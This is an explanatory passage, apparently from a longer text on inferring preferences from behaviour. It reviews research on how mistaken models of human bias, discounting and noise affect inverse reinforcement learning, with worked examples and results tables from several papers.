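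To find out which mistakes are most harmful, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person choosing routes across four grids with patches of lava. The person picked the best route from one set, and an observer who assumed a different set inferred how much the person minded lava and long journeys. Regret in the table is the reward a robot loses by learning from the wrong set of routes instead of the right one.

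| Routes the observer thinks the person considered | Did the person consider the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | no | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some extra | no | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the mistake usually didn't change the robot's behaviour. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In one of these, the person had only two bad routes to choose from and picked the slightly better one. Every other route the observer considered was shorter and crossed less lava, so the observer concluded that the person preferred long routes through lava.

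The small negative regret in the second row means the wrong set sometimes helped by chance. Freedman and colleagues prove that these gains and losses cancel on average if the person would pick the same route from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. They suggest that observers should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the disastrous combination in the last row less likely.

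That advice fits the random sets of routes, but it would not help with the peanut shopper, because the robot's mistake was to assume that the shopper had considered more options than they had. Human oversights also aren't random. In a further simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the observer assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This mistake alone gave a regret of 0.67.

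### How the optimistic and pessimistic results fit together

Hong and colleagues' bound and Skalse and Abate's counterexamples are compatible because they apply to different sets of reward functions. If the reward function can contain loans and bets of any size, many versions of it produce exactly the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour. The log-probability of each action is then flat in some directions instead of bending downwards, so no positive c exists and the bound doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues' experiments avoided this by leaving only one number unknown.

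Skalse and Abate treat a guarantee as broken if it fails for a single reward function, however unusual, whereas Hong and colleagues ask how far off the observer will be on average for one particular reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that their worst-case approach can be too strict when some reward functions are much more likely than others. If the true reward function almost certainly belongs to a set for which a guarantee holds, and the observer considers only that set, the observer's answer will almost certainly be good.

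Skalse and Abate are more critical of Hong and colleagues' measure of error in the reward, the squared distance between parameters. Suppose two shops are equally far away, and the demonstrator values them at 5 and 5.1. Inferring values of 5.1 and 5 gives a very small error but reverses the preference, while inferring 50 and 51 gives a large error but preserves it. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether strong log-concavity normally holds.

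Hong and colleagues chose this measure because nobody can predict how much an error will matter in a new environment. In the original row of squares, valuing the café at 8.9 instead of 10 does no harm, since the walker should go right either way. But suppose the café moves so that its reward arrives six steps later than the kiosk's. With a γ of 0.9, the café's true value of 10 is discounted to 5.3, which is still more than the kiosk's 5. The inferred value of 8.9 is discounted to 4.7, so an assistant relying on it would send the walker to the wrong place. Skalse and Abate show that, unless the reward function is restricted, none of the standard models of the demonstrator can guarantee success after the transition probabilities or γ change, even if the model is correct.

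Watching the demonstrator in several environments makes transfer more reliable. In one set of simulations in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer had a correct model of the demonstrator and saw 100 demonstrations. The loss in the worst of 1,000 new environments was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from a single environment, and 0.03 when they came from ten varied environments.

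The paper also extends its transfer guarantee to demonstrators who don't match the observer's model, provided that one slightly different reward function would explain their behaviour in every environment. The inferred reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does, and further demonstrations can't remove the remaining loss. A wrong β can meet this condition because it only rescales the rewards. It still causes some loss because the paper scores a policy on both its reward and its randomness, and rescaling the rewards changes the balance between them. By Skalse and Abate's standards, which depend only on the reward, the same rescaling would cause no loss.

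A short-sighted demonstrator generally doesn't meet the condition. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 two steps away and a reward of 3 ten steps away, a demonstrator with a γ of 0.8 and a β of 1 chooses the far reward 42% of the time. An observer who knows the near reward's value but assumes a γ of 0.99 can match this figure by inferring that the far reward is worth 0.73. If the far reward then moves to three steps away, the demonstrator chooses it 71% of the time, but the observer predicts 43%. No single value for the far reward fits both environments, so the guarantee doesn't cover this demonstrator.

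## Can the error be learned from behaviour instead of assumed?

Most of the observers so far assumed a formula for the demonstrator's error, and the wrong formula could lead them to confident mistakes. An observer with plenty of data might instead try to learn the planner and the reward function together, without assuming anything about either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't identify the pair, however much of it the observer sees.

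### Three explanations for any behaviour

The short-sighted walker goes left from square 2 and right from squares 3 and 4. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly. The table applies them to the walker.

| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Makes these moves whatever the rewards are | 0 everywhere | Nothing matters to the walker |
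| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the walker makes, 0 for any other | Every move is already perfect |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the walker makes, 0 for any other | Every move is a mistake |

The true explanation, a γ of 0.5 and a café worth 10, fits the moves no better than these alternatives do. A planner that ignores rewards would make the same moves under any reward function, so the behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

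Whatever an assistant does, some reward function fits the demonstrator's behaviour and makes the assistant's loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Watching the walker in more places doesn't help, because all three explanations in the table can be extended to fit whatever the walker does next. Varied environments can resolve the important ambiguities when the demonstrator is known to be optimal.

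### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out its planner and reward function.

Such a program becomes a program for the behaviour if we add one step that applies the planner to the reward function. An explanation therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The explanations in the table need only a description of the behaviour and a line or two of extra code, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

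Every explanation also has an opposite, with the rewards reversed, that fits the behaviour equally well. Suppose we change the sign of the walker's rewards, so that the kiosk is worth −5 and the café −10, and add a step to the planner that changes the signs back before planning. The walker behaves exactly as before, and the program is only slightly longer. An assistant that accepted this version would try to keep the walker away from both places.

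Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because it runs as fast as the behaviour it reproduces. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because an explanation can use a fixed habit on some squares and a reward for exactly the right moves on the others.

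Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the behaviour. It has to include the size of each bias in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and people, and even change when a researcher asks the same person again.

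This part of the argument is weaker, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. The argument shows that the reasonable explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If people's brains contain something like preferences and a faulty planner, the shortest description of their behaviour might be a description of those two parts. But the version with the signs reversed would be almost as short, and which one was shorter could depend on the programming language.

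Paul Christiano had already described the difficulty without the mathematics in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought that nobody knew how to get from even this table to a reasonable account of what the person wants.

His reason is that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine has to separate their mistakes from the behaviour it should keep, and an accurate model isn't enough for that. He therefore calls the model of the person's errors "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

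### Assumptions that could separate wants from errors

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. One such assumption would be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the walker who hates cafés and keeps going to them, but not the walker who makes every move perfectly, so one assumption isn't enough.

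An observer can also learn a person's errors from tasks where it is already known what the person wants. When Daniel Filan interviewed Rohin Shah on a podcast in 2020, he mentioned a method from economics in which researchers pay participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one, however much the participant values the prize.

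Even this assumes that the person judges the odds correctly. The earlier optimist, with an ω of 0.26 and a prize worth 10, would see a rise in the chance of winning from 20% to 40% as a rise from 77% to 90%.

Evidence about the demonstrator's internal reasoning might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob. Only one pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and infer from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that he will probably win. The two explanations give her opposite reward functions.

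If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would then know what she wanted, as long as the variable names meant what they seemed to mean. A brain has no labelled variables, so an observer who looked inside one would still have to decide what each signal stood for.

An observer who knows what an agent wants can't always infer what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies agents that choose the best action according to their own model of the world. One of its examples is a medical AI that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments. Some patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the world can both fit everything the observer has seen and still imply different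 best treatments for these patients, so the observer can't predict which one the AI will choose. In other cases, the observed behaviour rules out some choices.

### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues tested how much an observer can learn in practice with a few such assumptions. They always assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer knows the rewards in some of the environments or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

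The assumption that a person plans the same way in every environment is hard to make precise, because a list of what to do in each one is technically a planner too. In the interview with Filan, Shah said that in practice this meant using one neural network for all the environments, since neural networks tend to favour simple patterns. The researchers still call the assumption strong, because people may make different errors in different tasks. It also leaves out people who are still learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that most earlier methods for learning a person's errors treat that person's policy as fixed over time.

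The demonstrators moved around randomly generated 14 × 14 grids with walls. Seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. At each step, a demonstrator could stay put or try to move in one of four directions, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. There were six kinds of demonstrator: an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner with a short horizon, a planner overconfident that its moves would succeed, and an underconfident one. Each kind had versions with and without Boltzmann noise.

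The researchers represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated updates of the Bellman equation. A move on a grid leads at most to a neighbouring square, so a square's new value depends only on the squares around it. The network applies the same small set of weights around every square to calculate a Q-value for each action, takes the largest, and repeats this ten times.

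In an exact planner, the transition probabilities and γ determine these weights. The network learns the weights from data, so it can also learn a faulty planner. For example, smaller weights on the neighbouring squares would act like a lower γ, and weights that left out the chance of slipping would act like overconfidence.

If the rewards are known, the computer trains the network by adjusting its weights until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's. If the weights are known, it adjusts the rewards instead.

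Algorithm 1 is for an observer who knows some of the rewards. It trains the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, freezes the weights, and then infers the rewards behind another 1,000 policies.

Algorithm 2 is for an observer who knows none of the rewards for the 8,000 policies but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network on 7,000 separate policies from a simulated optimal planner. It then uses the network to make an initial guess at the demonstrator's rewards, and adjusts the weights and rewards together. Only its starting point keeps the network near the optimal planner during this last stage. Filan suggested penalising the network for moving away, and Shah agreed that this would probably have been better.

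### Learned planners against assumed ones

The researchers scored each observer by planning optimally with its inferred rewards and measuring the true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They averaged the results over ten runs. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner and then inferred rewards without adjusting it to the demonstrator. In the last column, they replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumes optimal planning.

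| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | Algorithm 2 (optimal start) | Exact optimal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
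| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated with noise | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Myopic with noise | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Underconfident with noise | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
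| **Average** | **67.0** | **79.7** | **89.5** | **86.4** | **71.9** |

Without the optimal start, Algorithm 2 earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. Positive and negative rewards in the grids roughly balanced, so random guessing would earn about zero. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore describes a real problem for a learning algorithm, but a fairly loose assumption was enough to avoid it here.

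On average, both learning algorithms did better than the same network with either assumption built in, but most of this advantage came from coping with noise. Over the six demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality did as well as learning, and all three methods averaged about 87%. An observer who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and assumed Boltzmann rationality if it was and optimality if it wasn't, would average 85.7% over all twelve, almost as good as Algorithm 2.

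Algorithm 1's result for noisy hyperbolic discounters is the clearest sign that a network learned a systematic error. It earned over 98% of the possible reward, while the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality earned 77% with naive discounters and 75% with sophisticated ones. For noisy myopia, Algorithm 1 improved on the Boltzmann assumption by about five percentage points. For noisy overconfidence it did worse, although it had 7,000 examples with known rewards. The study didn't include optimism.

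Using a network also lowered performance when there was no error to learn. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1%, but Algorithm 1 earned only 86.9%. The exact planner also earned between 96% and 99% with the noise-free hyperbolic, overconfident and underconfident demonstrators, even though its model of them was wrong. Shah and colleagues conclude that the observer gains much less by learning the planner than it loses by replacing an exact calculation with a network. They recommend combining flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

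Part of the loss may come from using only ten rounds of updates. Each round spreads information about a reward by just one square, while opposite corners of the grid are 26 moves apart even without walls. Shah told Filan he thought the network's horizon was too short to represent optimal planning exactly, so it was probably somewhat short-sighted itself.

The comparison with the exact planner also depends on the demonstrator having no noise. With noise, the exact planner's score fell to 48% for the two hyperbolic discounters and to 9% for the optimal and overconfident demonstrators, and its overall average was lower than either learning algorithm's. A better baseline would be an exact planner that allowed for Boltzmann noise. The researchers didn't report results for one, but Shah said in the interview that it would do better than the network trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

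### What the score leaves out

In these grids, the best policy is usually to walk to the square with the highest reward and stay there. As Shah explained to Filan, the score therefore depends mostly on whether the observer identifies that square. A hyperbolic discounter who eventually reaches it reveals where it is, even if the route is odd. This helps explain how an observer with the wrong model could earn 96%. The observer could still be badly wrong about how the other six rewards compare.

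Myopia is the exception among the noiseless errors. Even the exact planner earned only 87.5%, perhaps because the best square was sometimes beyond the demonstrator's horizon.

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each observer could predict a demonstrator's moves after the walls changed but the rewards did not. The table shows the results for the optimal demonstrator without noise.

| Observer | Reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
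|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Exact optimal planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult for every observer. But the observer with useless rewards predicted most accurately, and the one with the best rewards predicted least accurately. The same was true for the other five demonstrators without noise. A researcher who didn't know the true rewards and chose the method that predicted most accurately would have picked the one with the worst rewards, which is the danger Christiano described.

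The observer also had far more data than a person could provide, because it saw what the demonstrator would do on every open square, not just along one path. At least half of each grid was open, so the 7,000 policies with known rewards contain nearly 700,000 choices. The researchers list the lack of real tasks and real people as a core limitation.

By the time of the interview, Shah mostly agreed that Boltzmann rationality is a reasonable default when the observer doesn't know what errors the person makes, although he still expected an observer using it to mistake systematic errors for preferences. He was fairly confident that it wouldn't work to learn a reward function from behaviour alone and then have a machine maximise it. He preferred an assistant that infers preferences from many sources and keeps checking its plans with the person.

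### Skipping the planner

An observer who only wants the reward function doesn't need to write down a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to map behaviour directly to rewards. Like Algorithm 1, their method needs examples of behaviour with known rewards. But Algorithm 1 learns how rewards lead to behaviour and then searches for rewards that would produce the behaviour it observes, while the newer method learns to predict the rewards without that search.

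One part of the network condenses a set of demonstrations into a list of numbers that describes the task. Another part uses these numbers to predict the reward in a given state. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and the true reward.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average of the reward functions that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their probability. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that planning with this average earns as much expected reward as any plan based on the same behaviour could. The guarantee holds for any kind of error, even one nobody has described, as long as the new demonstrations come from the same distribution as the training examples.

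The two walkers who make identical moves show what this guarantee means. One has a γ of 0.5 and a café worth 10, and the other has a γ of 0.9 and a café worth 6. If the training examples contain equally many of each, the network will learn to predict 8, which is wrong for both. If nine in ten are the patient kind, it will predict 6.4. The method can't tell the walkers apart from their behaviour, so its prediction depends on how common each kind was in the training data.

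Schwarzer and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' grid experiment with 30 runs, 5,000 training policies and another 2,000 to check the training. Their method came close to the maximum score for every kind of demonstrator and did at least as well as Algorithm 1 on all of them. Much of the loss in the 2019 result therefore seems to have come from passing the data through a learned planner, and an observer with enough known rewards can avoid it. But the experiment used the same score, so it still mainly tested whether the observer could find the best square.

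They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using demonstrations whose errors were far stranger than human ones. In one test, the demonstrator drew circles around a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the true goal. In another, it only reached towards where an object should go and never picked it up. The scores measure how close the arm or object stayed to its goal on average, where 1 means at the goal and 0 means no closer than at the start.

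| Task and demonstrations | Inferred rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point, circles in the wrong place | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Move an object, circles in the wrong place | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Move an object, reaching gestures only | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Three standard methods that imitate the demonstrator or assume good demonstrations scored zero or below on all of these. A consistent error did little harm even when it was extreme, because the network could learn to reverse it. Heavy random noise did more harm because it destroys information about the goal. A person who always misjudges in the same way may therefore be easier to learn from than one who errs at random, if the observer has examples with known rewards.

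Those examples are the main obstacle. The results in the table used 12.8 million labels from the simulator, covering 10,000 states in each of 1,280 tasks. With 80 tasks and 100 labels per task, the score for reaching a point fell from 0.93 to 0.50, and the score for moving an object, again with circles in the wrong place, fell to 0.02. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and a robot trained on its predictions exploited those errors.

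### Choosing the environments and combining the methods

An observer who can't collect that much data might choose it more carefully. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) selects the test environments that should be most informative about the limits on someone's planning. For instance, we could tell the two walkers apart by placing each of them one step from both the café and a kiosk worth 7. Impatience makes no difference when both rewards are equally close, so the walker who values the café at 10 goes there and the one who values it at 6 goes to the kiosk. This approach assumes a fixed family of planners with a few unknown parameters, as Evans and colleagues' model of hyperbolic discounting does, so it won't discover an error outside that family.

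*AssistanceZero* (2025) is closer to the middle course that Shah and colleagues recommended. It trains assistants to help people build houses in a simulated world, which requires a model of how people build. Some of its models combine imitation of recorded human behaviour with explicit planning. These combined models predicted people's actions well and built houses about as fast as the human participants. The results don't show whether the models separated people's mistakes from their goals.

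Methods that learn from known rewards are also harder to apply to real people than to simulated ones, because researchers can usually be sure of what someone wants only by giving them a goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did with coloured tiles when they measured β. A participant who collects points for reaching a picture of a donut shop isn't tempted in the way a hungry person is. Present bias is also weaker for money than for other rewards, so a planner learned from points or payments could be accurate in the laboratory but underestimate how strongly temptation affects the same person's everyday choices.

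## If the discounting is known exactly, can the preferences be recovered?

Suppose an observer knows exactly how a person discounts the future, whether they foresee their own changes of mind, and how noisily they choose. Suppose also that the observer can watch the person for as long as it likes. Skalse and Abate, in the paper that introduced the gym example, prove that the observer may still be unable to work out what would be best for the person, if "best" means anything other than what the person's own discounting favours.

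### One free number for each state

Each evening, a person either watches a late film or goes to bed early and feels rested the next day. Going to bed has no value in itself. The person gives a reward that is a day away half the weight of an immediate one, and chooses by a softmax rule with a β of 1. An observer who records these choices for years finds that the person picks the film 73% of the time. The film must therefore be worth 1 more than half the value of feeling rested, but many pairs of values satisfy this.

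| Film tonight | Rested tomorrow | Chance of choosing the film | Better choice with γ = 0.5 | Better choice with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 73% | film (4 against 3) | early night (5.4 against 4) |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | film (2 against 1) | film (2 against 1.8) |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | film (1 against 0) | film (1 against 0) |

Watching what the person does the next day doesn't help. If they can go running or read, adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change which one they choose.

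The rows differ by what researchers call potential shaping. It starts by giving every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), with 0 for the end of the task, and then changes the rewards:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Boltzmann-rational behaviour depends only on the differences between Q-values, so it stays the same. With γ = 0.5, setting Φ to 4 for the morning and 2 for the evening turns the first row of the table into the second. The loans that misled an observer with a slightly wrong γ work the same way.

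*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) counts how much about the rewards remains unknown. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The frequencies of the four actions in each state add up to 1, so behaviour gives only 30 independent numbers. That leaves 10 free numbers, one for each state, because a Q-value combines an immediate reward with the value of everything that follows, and the person's choices show only how these totals compare. Economists had found the same limit by 2002, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains.

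With exponential discounting, the ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing changes. If the person in the example has a γ of 0.5 and a helper uses the same γ, the film is the best choice in every row of the table. But if the helper uses a γ of 0.9, the best choice depends on the row. It also depends on the row if the environment changes so that an early night leaves the person rested for two days instead of one. With a γ of 0.5, the early night is then worth 4.5 in the first row, which is more than the film, but only 1.5 in the second, which is not.

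### The same ambiguity with hyperbolic discounting

A weight of one half on tomorrow could also come from hyperbolic discounting with a k of 1, so the table describes a hyperbolic discounter too. For longer tasks, we need to say how the person expects to behave later. Skalse and Abate write d(t) for the weight on a reward at delay t, and define a Q-value for each way of planning:

naive Q(s, a) = expected { r(s, a) + total from s′ under the plan that looks best today }

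sophisticated Q(s, a) = expected { r(s, a) + total from s′ under the person's own later choices }

Both totals use today's weights d(1), d(2) and so on. In the gym example, buying a membership has a naive Q-value of +1 and a sophisticated Q-value of −1. Skalse and Abate then make each planner noisy by putting its Q-values into the Boltzmann formula. Their sophisticated planner foresees how its preferences will change, but not its own random errors.

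Their Theorems 6 and 7 describe exactly what unlimited observation of behaviour reveals about these planners. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if, in each state, their Q-values differ by the same amount for every action. The amount can differ between states, and any choice of amounts corresponds to some reward function, so there is again one free number per state.

Here, however, no simple formula gives the new rewards. A change that cancels out from one step away may not cancel out from two steps away, so we have to work backwards from the end of the task. Suppose we change the benefit of exercise in the gym example from 30 to 0 and its cost from 16 to 1. At the gym door, exercising is still worth −1, so the person goes home as often as before. Seen from the start, however, exercising now looks worth −0.5 instead of +2, which would deter a naive person from buying.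 To restore the old behaviour, we have to change the reward for buying from −1 to +1. A sophisticated person never expected to exercise, so their reward for buying can stay at −1.

A sophisticated person who gets a benefit of 30 from exercise can therefore behave exactly like one who gets nothing from it. With a γ of 0.9, joining and exercising would be worth 8.9 to the first and −1.9 to the second.

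Theorems 8 and 9 show that such cases are common. Suppose a helper uses the inferred rewards with a different discount function from the demonstrator's. If the two functions differ at any delay that could matter, Theorem 8 guarantees an environment where, for every true reward function, another fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly but leads to different behaviour under the helper's discounting. If the helper discounts exponentially, the two reward functions can have different optimal policies.

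Theorem 9 covers almost every environment, but requires the two discount functions to give different weights to the next step. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 1 gives the next step a weight of 0.5, so the theorem applies to a helper with a γ of 0.9 but not to one with a γ of 0.5. Theorem 8 still applies to the second helper, because the weights two steps ahead differ (1/3 for the discounter and 1/4 for the helper).

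Both theorems hold even when preferences don't change over time, as when a short-sighted demonstrator has a constant γ of 0.8 and a helper uses 0.99. Knowing exactly how short-sighted a person is lets an observer avoid false conclusions, but it doesn't provide enough information to plan for that person with more foresight.

The proofs cover only tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. Hyperbolic weights (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) add up to infinity, so a task that never ended could have an infinite value. The theorems also assume a fixed environment and allow any reward function. An observer who considers some reward functions more likely than others can still make a reasonable guess.

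For example, suppose the observer initially thinks that the film and feeling rested could each be worth anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. With a γ of 0.9, the early night is better whenever feeling rested is worth more than 2.5. After unlimited observation, the observer is 75% sure that the early night is better, a figure that depends on what the observer assumed at the start.

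### Several environments, or fewer possible rewards

The observer can learn more by changing the delay. Suppose the benefit of an early night arrives a day later, and the extra day of waiting is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 1 now gives the benefit a weight of 1/3. Someone who values the film at 4 and feeling rested at 6 will choose the film 88% of the time, compared with 79% for someone who values both at 2. A person's choices at the two delays give two equations, which are enough to find both values.

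Cao and colleagues prove that, under exponential discounting, an observer who sees behavior driven by the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can usually recover the rewards up to a constant added to all of them. Their proof doesn't cover hyperbolic discounting, and Skalse and Abate consider only one environment at a time, so neither paper establishes how many environments an observer would need to recover a hyperbolic discounter's rewards.

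*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments are "sufficiently different". Each environment leaves one unknown number per state, and both sets of unknowns must lead to the same rewards, which gives one equation for every state and action. The observer builds a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors in these equations, and the method works exactly when the matrix's rank is one less than twice the number of states.

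Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The observer has to estimate the action frequencies, and small errors in these can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. In the film example, the observer would need about 110 evenings with the longer delay to reach odds of 20 to 1 between the first two rows of the table.

Some rewards stay hidden no matter how many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the environment changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. If nothing a person does affects the weather, their choices won't show how much they love sunshine. This only matters once a helper can change the weather they get, for example by offering them a job in a sunnier city.

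An observer who can place the demonstrator in any environment may need only a few environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for this case, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Researchers could control the environment this way in a computer game, but not in somebody's career or marriage.

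The alternative is to consider fewer reward functions. If the observer already knows that the film is worth 4, then feeling rested must be worth 6, and one environment is enough. Rolland and colleagues show that describing the reward with a few features, such as distance and cost, also makes it easier to identify. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers rewards that change over time and favors explanations with the fewest changes. As before, these assumptions help only if they are true.

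### How economists separate impatience from taste

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) proves that if we know the present-bias factor b and the discount factor γ of sophisticated people with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, only one set of rewards fits their choices. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate.

This is because they fix the reward of one option at 0 in every state, as economists usually do. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes this kind of rule as a way to pick one reward function from the many that fit equally well. The film example has only one option in the morning, so the rule sets the value of feeling rested to 0 and selects the last row of the table. The resulting model predicts the person's evening choices perfectly,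 but a helper that used it with a γ of 0.9 would recommend the film even to someone whose true values were 4 and 6. Abbring and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a substantive assumption and that the data can't show it to be wrong.

They mainly want to estimate b and γ when both are unknown. Behaviour alone isn't enough, because for every pair of values, some rewards fit the behaviour perfectly. They therefore look for exclusion restrictions, which are variables that affect a person's future but not their present reward.

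One of their examples is a shopper choosing margarine. A rival brand's price doesn't change how much the shopper would enjoy this brand today, but it does help predict the rival's price next week. That matters to a shopper who knows that buying a brand creates a habit. If two situations differ only in the rival's price, the present reward for buying this brand is the same in both, and it drops out when we compare them:

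change in log-odds of buying = bγ × change in future value

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of buying this brand to the chance of buying none. If they change by 0.38 when the future value changes by 0.5, then bγ is 0.76. This simple version works in the second-to-last period, when the value of the final period doesn't depend on b or γ. Over longer horizons, the equation becomes a polynomial that can have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord (2018) had already found in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that a single exclusion restriction may not determine γ even when discounting is exponential.

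Separating b from γ requires a second exclusion restriction and at least three periods of choices. A b of 0.8 with a γ of 0.95 gives the next period a weight of 0.76, and so does a b of 0.9 with a γ of 0.844. The weights differ only for later periods, and two periods ahead they are 0.72 and 0.64. Abbring and colleagues conclude that the data usually identify b and γ in principle, but that researchers can estimate only their product precisely.

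A guarantee that holds in principle can also be weak. In a model with no final period, two exclusion restrictions leave at most J² possible pairs of b and γ, where J is the number of states. The margarine model has 120 states, so the limit is 14,400 pairs, although its roughly 3,400 exclusion restrictions should rule out most of them. An earlier study of the same purchases assumed exponential discounting and estimated a weekly γ of 0.41, which would reduce a reward four weeks away to under 3% of its value. This suggests that shoppers hardly look ahead when they buy margarine, so their purchases may be poor data for detecting present bias.

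Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for preference reversals more directly, for example by observing whether people pay to restrict their own later choices. Asking in advance would also help in the film example. Two days before the evening, a hyperbolic discounter who values the film at 4 and the early night at 6 prefers the early night (1.5 against 1.33), while one who values both at 2 still prefers the film (0.67 against 0.5). But these differences are small, so with a β of 1 each person would pick their preferred option only 54% of the time.

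*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) uses deadlines instead. If the rewards stay the same over time, any change in behaviour as the deadline approaches must come from having less time left. Under this assumption, and given pairs of actions with equal immediate rewards, Tsubota shows that choices uniquely determine b, γ and the rewards. The assumption would fail for someone whose work becomes more tiring as they near retirement, and the change in their preferences would look like discounting.

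These results cover only sophisticated people. In a study of women's decisions about mammograms, Fang and Wang (2015) tried to include people who partly foresee their present bias. They used exclusion restrictions to get more equations than unknowns, and argued that almost every data set would then determine all the unknowns.

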